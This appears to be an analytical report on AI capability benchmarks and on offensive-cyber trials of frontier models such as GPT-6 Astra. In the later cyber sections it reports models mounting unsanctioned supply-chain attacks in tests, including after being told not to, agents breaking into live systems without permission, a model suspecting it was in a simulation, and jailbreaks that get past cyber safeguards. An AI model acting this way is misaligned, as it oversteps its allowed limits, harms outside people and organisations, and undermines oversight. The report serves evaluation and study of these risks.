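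Mistakes matter less in real tasks, because an agent can often notice and correct them. In ARC-AGI-3, a wrong move usually lowers efficiency but doesn't lose the game. But an agent still needs all four abilities (exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning), so its success rates on each multiply. A hypothetical agent that managed each ability on half the levels, independently of the others, would manage all four on only 6% of levels. At 90% each, it would manage all four on 66%. This fits ARC Prize's observation that leading models play efficiently once they understand a game, since their score on a level then tends to rise from zero to nearly full marks.

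Converting scores to log-odds removes some of this distortion. For a score p, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each further unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores in the Standard harness convert as follows:

| Model | Released | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
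| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The best score rose by about 5 percentage points a month between the first two release dates and by about 24 a month between the last two. In log-odds, the rates are 0.8 and 1.0 a month, so most of the apparent acceleration over the summer comes from measuring in percentage points.

The conversion is only illustrative, because log-odds suit a chance of success or a share of items passed, and RHAE is neither. An agent that finishes every level in twice the human number of actions scores 25%, as does one that matches the human baseline on a quarter of the games and fails the rest. Both have log-odds of −1.1, although the first can complete every game. Small changes in a score near zero also shift its log-odds a lot. ARC Prize's April change to its scoring rules doubled Opus 4.6's score, which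 raised its log-odds by 0.7 without any change in the model. That is half the gain from Opus 5 to Astra.

### How Epoch's index combines many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

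score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

which is the same as saying that the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D). A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A test's slope determines how quickly it goes from hard to easy as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, the slope is 0.08 and the same rise takes about 35 points. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the rise would take about eleven months on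 ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

The ARC-AGI in this comparison must be ARC-AGI-1. The curve predicts a score of 72% for a model at 150, and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported that GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

The leading models' index values rise in nearly a straight line over time, even though the fit doesn't use release dates. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This is a good reason not to treat an index point as a fixed amount of ability, but it matters less for judging only whether ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster than scores on other tests would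 predict.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster than the index

Epoch's September 2026 page on Astra lists its index value as 167, a record according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. The other index values in this table come from a slightly earlier edition. Values vary a little between editions, and another edition lists Opus 4.6 at 155.6.

| Model | Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
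|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 62.7% |

Opus 4.6 had the best ARC-AGI-3 score at launch, but GPT-5.4 Pro led the index, at 158.6. Astra, released six months later, scored about 8 points higher, a rate of 17 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, the rate is about 16 points a year. Epoch AI put the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Individual values are uncertain by two or three points, so 2026 looks like a continuation of the faster trend, perhaps slightly above it.

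A steady rise on the index can still be large. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly double the time horizon measured by METR. If that still holds, the 12 points between Opus 4.6 and Astra correspond to a time horizon about five times as long.

But those 12 index points explain the ARC-AGI-3 gain only if scores on the test rise unusually steeply with the index. With ARC-AGI-1's slope of 0.21, a model that started at 0.5% and gained 12 points would reach about 6%. Reaching 62.7% requires a slope of about 0.48. The same calculation for ARC-AGI-2, from Grok 4's roughly 16% in August 2025 to Sol's 92.5%, gives about 0.3, so ARC-AGI-3 isn't the only test with a steep curve. A steep curve is also plausible because models tend to solve ARC-AGI-3's games either completely or not at all. Alternatively, recent models may have improved more at these games than in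 general, through practice on similar games or a real advance in learning from experience. The index alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Sol and Opus 5 make a single curve harder to defend, because they are half a point apart on the index but 22 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. With a slope of 0.48, that gap would require a difference of more than three index points. The uncertainty in their index values allows for a difference that large. The Standard harness may also handicap OpenAI's models by discarding their hidden reasoning, which could explain the gap too.

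### Whether the comparison is circular

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests in the index, among them ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ExploitBench but not ARC-AGI-3. Comparing ExploitBench with the index would partly compare the test with itself. The comparison with ARC-AGI-3 is only indirectly circular. If developers trained on ARC-like puzzles, the gains on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 would have raised the index slightly.

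ExploitBench is one of the 59 tests in Epoch AI's index, so comparing its gains with the index is slightly circular. Epoch AI uses the mean share of flags from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so OpenAI's 100%, which is a Cap Percent score, wouldn't enter the index in that form.

The bigger problem with using the index to judge exploitation is that it contains hardly any security tests. Astra could have improved exceptionally at exploitation without raising its score on the general index much. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber index that adds 34 security benchmarks. Epoch scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show whether security skills have improved faster than others over the long term. It can still reveal a one-off jump or a model that is unusually good at security.

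### How far benchmarks agree

The argument for a single index is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. So even quite different tests rank models in largely the same order, as one would expect if a general ability contributed to the scores.

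This agreement is less impressive for two reasons. First, some pairs of tests had only five models in common, and with five models, chance alone produces a correlation of 0.8 or more about once in 15 times. Second, newer models beat much older ones on almost any test, and METR's time-horizon data run from a 2019 model to one from late 2025. A high correlation over such a span is little help in ranking models released within a few months of each other, as Astra and its rivals were.

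The models' ranking changes from test to test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also beat Astra, although Opus 5 has less than half of Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Humanity's Last Exam requires specialised knowledge, which ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately excluded from their test.

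Different versions of a composite index can also give different results. OpenAI's table puts Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, barely above Sol's 60.9 and well below Fable 5.1's 65.7. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the same score for Astra and Fable 5.1 on a version with revised contents, so the revision removed a gap of 4.5 points. Astra used about a third as many output tokens per task as Fable 5.1.

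### ARC-AGI-3 and agentic work

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test agents, so its scores ought to resemble those on tests of practical, multi-step work. OpenAI's table allows a rough check with Opus 5 and Sol. Opus 5 beat Sol on ARC-AGI-3, both computer-use tests, and all five coding tests that list scores for both models. It also beat Sol on AutomationBench, which tests professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work through a command line. Sol did better on graduate-level science questions, advanced mathematics, ARC-AGI-2, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

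This pattern suggests that ARC-AGI-3 has more in common with agentic work than with ARC-AGI-2. But it comes from one pair of models, and the coding tests overlap in what they measure, so they aren't five independent confirmations. If the Standard harness lowered Sol's score, the match on ARC-AGI-3 could be a coincidence.

Astra is about 6 points ahead of Sol on the general index. On benchmarks with slopes between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI-1, that lead should raise log-odds by 0.5 to 1.2.

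| Test | Subject | Sol | Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% | 3.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Advanced mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineering | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.2 |
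| ExploitGym | Exploiting known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Multistep professional work | 53.6% | 59.3% | 0.2 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.0 |

OpenAI chose which tests to publish and had reason to include those on which Astra does well. Even so, the gain on ARC-AGI-3 is the largest in the table. Large gains on scientific computing and reverse engineering are evidence that Astra's improvement extends well beyond puzzle games. But the small gains on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam suggest that its ability to do practical work improved less than its ARC-AGI-3 score. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra gained only seven points, much less than one would expect from the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone.

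### How quickly tests saturate

Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-1 lasted longer than that, and the 2026 tests much less.

| Test | Released | Near its maximum | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | November 2025 | About six years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | July 2026 | About sixteen months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 | Under six months |
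| ExploitBench | May 2026 | September 2026 | Under four months |

The date for ARC-AGI-1 rests on a claim by Poetiq, which builds harnesses for ARC puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported the claim and described the test as largely solved. For ARC-AGI-2, the table uses the release date of the first models to score above 90%. A lower threshold would give an earlier date, because Poetiq had already reported 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025, compared with an average of 60% for people.

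Scores on both older tests rose unevenly. On ARC-AGI-1, the best score rose from about 20% in 2020 to nearly 80% in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed its o3 reasoning model. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score among general-purpose models rose from about 16% in August 2025 to over 90% eleven months later. This pattern fits the logistic curve, in which scores stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. The index's growth rate has also doubled since 2024, which would by itself halve the time a line of models takes to climb any given curve.

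ExploitBench saturated quickly in large part because Claude Mythos Preview had already earned 60% of the flags in the first published results. A benchmark that starts with scores that high can saturate within months without unusually fast progress.

The gain on ARC-AGI-3 is more surprising, since the best score at launch was 0.50%. But that score came from the Standard harness, where models still haven't saturated the test. Nobody has published scores for the launch models in the Provider Adapter. If some of them would have scored 10% or 20% with better memory, the real gain was smaller than the difference between 0.50% and 99.9%.

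### What scores near 0% and 100% conceal

A test that is too hard can hide progress. GPT-5.5 scored nearly four points higher than Opus 4.6 on the index but slightly lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, despite its much better result in Nvidia's harness.

Near the top of the scale, tiny differences in score look large when converted back into ability. Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter include 98.0% and 99.9%, a difference of about one game in 55. In log-odds, that difference is 3.0, as large as the gain from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness, but one game is too little evidence for a difference in ability that large.

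Epoch treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A perfect score on ExploitBench therefore can't push a model's index value up without limit.

Tests on which GPT-6 Astra scored well below the maximum can still show progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that a later model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and by 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science.

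### Flawed items and false ceilings

Scores on some benchmarks level off before 100% because part of the test is broken. If an answer key is wrong or a grading program rejects correct solutions, a model can't earn those points legitimately, however capable it is. Models' scores then cluster below the highest legitimate score, and progress appears to have stopped.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software-repair tasks, found a problem of this kind. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem properly might therefore score only about 84%. The exact ceiling is uncertain, because a faulty test may reject some correct solutions and accept others, and because OpenAI didn't audit the problems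 that models usually passed.

The same audit found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A model that has memorised the original repair can reproduce it and pass even a faulty test. A score higher than a model could reach without memorised answers would therefore be better evidence of memorisation than of skill.

Epoch corrects for flawed items where it knows how many there are. In the first version of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult math problems, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had errors. The index therefore treats 57% as the maximum score on those tiers, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. This correction assumes that models get no marks on the flawed problems, which may not be true if a model makes the same mistake as the answer key.

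Flawed tasks might also be keeping models from scoring much above 74% on DeepSWE. Astra, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all score between 73.7% and 74.1%, although Gemini 3.8 Flash is well behind the other two on most tests in OpenAI's table. Such a limit would explain the similar scores, but they could also be a coincidence, and only an audit of the tasks could settle it.

The highest achievable score on ExploitGym matters more for judging Astra. If 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and OpenAI counted only intended flaws, Astra's 42.4% would be 61% to 71% of the highest achievable score. On ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, the highest achievable score must be close to 100%, because Astra reached or almost reached the maximum on both.

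## Cyber trials on networks, devices and real software

ExploitBench and ExploitGym give an agent a known flaw and a prepared target. In other trials, the agent may have to find the flaw itself, cross a whole network or attack a product in current use. If exploit scores reflect a broader offensive skill, models that improved on the benchmarks should also have improved in these trials.

### Irregular's tests of Astra

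Irregular, a company that develops cyber defences and tests AI systems for offensive skills, assessed GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI describes this as third-party testing and used it in its safety assessment. Irregular writes that it "worked with OpenAI", and neither company says who paid for the testing.

The assessment had three parts. In FrontierCyber, an agent pursues goals against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios in which an agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. The 22 Atomic Challenges each test a narrow skill.

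| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The first two gains are 1.2 and 1.4 in log-odds, compared with 0.5 on ExploitGym. Astra's advantage over Sol was therefore larger on unprepared targets and long operations than on ExploitGym's known flaws, although ten scenarios are a small sample.

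Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and Sol completed six. The 59% average is more relevant to a live operation, because a failed attack on a real network may alert its owners.

Astra improved at exploitation but not noticeably at evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, at least on these few tasks. Evasion was the only Atomic group with much room left for improvement. Astra averaged 100% in the other two, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been evasion challenges.

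Irregular's difficulty ratings for FrontierCyber challenges did not reliably predict how often models solved them. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw, so the 86 successes do not represent 86 new flaws.

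Astra did find several zero-days, and Irregular describes three in general terms:

- In a widely used open-source database system, Astra ran its own code with the privileges of the server program.
- In a common browser's JavaScript engine, it also achieved code execution, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a complete attack would need a second flaw.
- On a modern, up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

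The mobile flaw is a real security failure in a current product, but it comes nowhere near giving an attacker control of the phone. The database flaw is the most serious of the three, since an attacker would need only network access to a vulnerable server. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the companies and projects responsible.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole intrusion on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small company. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a secondary summary, gives AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete it. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best of seven models AISI had tested by March 2026, completed about 16 of the steps on average.

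In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 was the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it finished two of ten. A later checkpoint of Mythos finished six of ten, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*, which could not check the figure against AISI's own page. The difference between three and six successes could easily be luck, since two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing each run would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

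The range has weak security controls and no active defenders, and AISI planted a route through it. Finishing it shows that an agent can sustain a long attack without human help, but not that it could do so undetected.

The results also show that exploit scores can track success on a network only loosely. In ExploitBench's common harness, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited none. On The Last Ones, they were one success apart in ten runs each. So few runs could hide a moderate difference, but not one as large as the gap on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on AISI's expert-level single tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%. The results probably differ because an intruder in a weakly defended network seldom needs a new exploit for something as difficult as V8.

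AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger controls and no planted route. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

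Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least about 74% on this network, at 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs had the same target. The result is still striking because Sol never got through on this network, despite having scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and solved 30.3% of ExploitGym.

The agents had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research division, and AISI told them nothing else about how to proceed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made this easier than an attack on a well-run company:

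- A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps to protect stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

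Because of the router error, AISI describes the starting point as "assumed compromise". The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once they have some access to a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside.

Real networks can also be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no old, neglected systems and no employees to make mistakes. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says Zero Energy may be more secure than many live business networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

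### Simulated supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target depends on. AISI gave Astra difficult security tasks in a simulation and recorded how often it attacked software projects outside the task. The result depends partly on skill but mostly on whether the model stays within its instructions.

Astra's system card and a report that AISI published on September 28 give quite different rates. According to Gooding's summary of the system card in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions didn't address internet use, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. In the AISI report, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain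 attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

The rates probably differ because they come from different tests, as AISI calls the September work a "new evaluation". A different definition of the behaviour is unlikely to explain the gap. The 29.2% covers only completed attacks, while the 12% seems to include attempts, so on the same scenarios the 29.2% figure should have been the lower one. The scenarios or instructions in September must have made such attacks more likely, but neither account explains how. The two figures can't be averaged, and neither measures how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, since the first test deliberately used tasks on which earlier attempts had failed.

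These results are also weak evidence that the attacks would work. In the system card's test, other AI models generated the result of every command, so an attack succeeded if the simulating model treated it as plausible. Real developers might be harder to fool than these models.

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra often suspected that its surroundings weren't real, and it may have behaved differently as a result. But a model doesn't have to be in a simulation to pursue an unsanctioned attack. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in an incident during AISI's own testing, and AISI says the agents in that incident acted against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an analysis of why the model did this.

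### Finds in real software

OpenAI says Astra found and used two zero-days in V8 while working on the recent-flaws version of ExploitBench. Astra already had a known flaw to work with and didn't need to find new ones, so its skill extends from exploitation to discovery, at least in V8. OpenAI said at launch that it was disclosing both flaws to V8's maintainers. The launch documents don't cite a patch or a public report from the maintainers, either of which would independently confirm the finds.

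OpenAI's security experts also ran longer trials on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. They gave Astra the source code, working copies and standard research tools, then asked it to find unknown flaws and compromise each target. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research.

In the browser trial, Astra found several new flaws and ran code outside the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. In the kernel trial, it raised its privileges above an ordinary user's within 12 hours.

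These trials are closer to real offensive work than anything in ExploitBench, because Astra had to find flaws in finished products and defeat their defences. But OpenAI ran the trials itself and is withholding the products' names while people install fixes. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) notes that nobody had independently reproduced any of the company's launch figures when the model came out. OpenAI also doesn't say how many targets it tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the two successes.

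A serious break-in may need no new software flaw, as AISI found on its own research platform. Its engineers used leading models to look for weaknesses there, and one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The path combined five separate steps, and the search cost less than £150 in model usage. AISI says routine checks would have been unlikely to reveal it. Exploit benchmarks don't test the skill of noticing how a system's settings combine.

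Agents have also got into live systems without permission. Besides the Hugging Face incident, Help Net Security reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's evaluations, and that an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare statistics portal. These cases show that some real targets are vulnerable, but not how well protected those targets were or how many similar attempts failed.

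### An expert's reading of the transcripts

A model can produce a successful exploit through skill or by trying everything. Seunghyun Lee, co-author of ExploitBench, read Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts one by one to see which it had done. He has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder, he concluded that the model works like a "fairly competent browser / JS engine security researcher".

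Lee says that in one case the model reproduced a known flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for more than a year. The dataset also includes flaws with no public exploit or report, which makes it less likely that the model was only repeating published work.

Lee's judgement is useful because few people are qualified to make it, but it is one person's opinion. He knew which model's transcripts he was reading and had no comparable human transcripts. He judged only work that began with a known flaw and its patch, so his opinion doesn't cover skill at finding flaws or running an intrusion.

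### What OpenAI's "Critical" level means

OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits, of all severity levels, in many hardened and critical real-world systems without human intervention.
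2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states the claim less strictly. It describes a model that, if suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and devise exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance. This version does not require the systems to be critical or the exploits to cover all severity levels.

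ExploitBench can't establish either condition because it gives models known flaws in one program. OpenAI's decisions show that the company doesn't treat the score as sufficient. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI classed it one level lower, at High. For Astra, OpenAI also considered ExploitGym, the recent V8 flaws, reverse engineering, the 22 Sandbox Bench targets and a test of finding flaws in two browser engines. The rest of the evidence came from the browser and kernel trials and Irregular's assessment.

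The two expert-led trials come closest to meeting the first condition, with unaided zero-day exploits against hardened products, but two products are not "many". Irregular's finding that Astra beat no fully hardened target seems to contradict these results. The test setups may explain the difference, since OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task), while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened", but this can't be checked while the targets remain secret.

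On this evidence, the designation is reasonable as a precaution, but OpenAI hasn't publicly demonstrated the first condition as written. Zero Energy later provided better support for the second, because Astra had a single broad goal and no human help, and the network had serious defences. The main weakness of that evidence is the router error, since an attack "from start to finish" should include getting into the network.

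### What the released model will do

Nearly all these results measure what a model can do with some or all of its safeguards off. AISI disabled the safeguards for Zero Energy. For ExploitBench, Gooding writes that OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards, while OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that the results reflect Daybreak Blue, its access level for approved defenders. Both accounts describe access that ordinary customers don't have.

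The system card reports how often each model completes two kinds of security request with and without this special access:

| Request | Sol, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (authorised mock attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is much better at exploitation than Sol, but by default it completes fewer exploit requests. A higher ExploitBench score therefore doesn't mean that a model gives the public more help with developing exploits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

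These safeguards can fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59.0%, though OpenAI had built the set from attacks on earlier models. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place and is still testing them.

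A provider's filters also protect only its own model from misuse. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without such filters, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models would match Astra between January and April 2027. Results with safeguards off would then be a better guide to what attackers can use.

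### An early sign or a single step?

The exploit scores may be an early sign of wider offensive ability. Developing an exploit requires an agent to form a hypothesis, test it, recover from failure and build its own tools. AISI saw the same behaviour in the Zero Energy runs. Astra's results also fit this interpretation, since it did better than Sol on known flaws, recent flaws, current products, long scenarios and a hardened network.

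The evidence that exploit scores and trial results are connected is stronger than the evidence that the scores give early warning. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, before ExploitBench came out in May, so that benchmark could not have given advance warning. Astra's perfect score came before the Zero Energy results, but AISI tested the model on that range later, and it may already have been able to solve it. The connection also doesn't show that better exploitation caused the other gains, since a general improvement in reasoning and persistence could have raised all these results.

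The other reading is that exploit benchmarks measure one step of an attack, and the practical effect of that step depends on everything around it. This fits the results that the first reading can't easily explain. Mythos Preview's large lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench almost disappeared on The Last Ones, Sol had no success on Zero Energy despite respectable scores on exploit benchmarks, and Astra got better at exploitation but not at evasion.

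The other steps haven't all stayed equally difficult:

| What an attack also needs | What the trials found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Astra found zero-days in browsers, a kernel, a database system and a mobile device | How often a search of a given product would succeed |
| Access | The models solved Zero Energy from a starting point inside its defences | Whether they could have got in from outside |
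| Cost | A median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra | The cost of failed attempts on harder or unfamiliar targets |
| Reliability | Astra averaged 59% on long scenarios and succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy | How results vary between networks |
| Defence | No security team responded on either of AISI's ranges | Whether a team would detect and stop an agent |

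Discovery and cost now look like much weaker obstacles than they did in early 2026. Defence is the least tested obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours, which would have given an alert security team time to respond. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

The first reading is a fair guide for comparing two generations of models, because the better exploit developer has usually also been the better attacker, but the second is more useful for estimating harm. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from starting points both inside and outside the network, which should show how much of Astra's success depended on its initial access. Measuring the effect of defence would require another trial with people trying to stop the attack.
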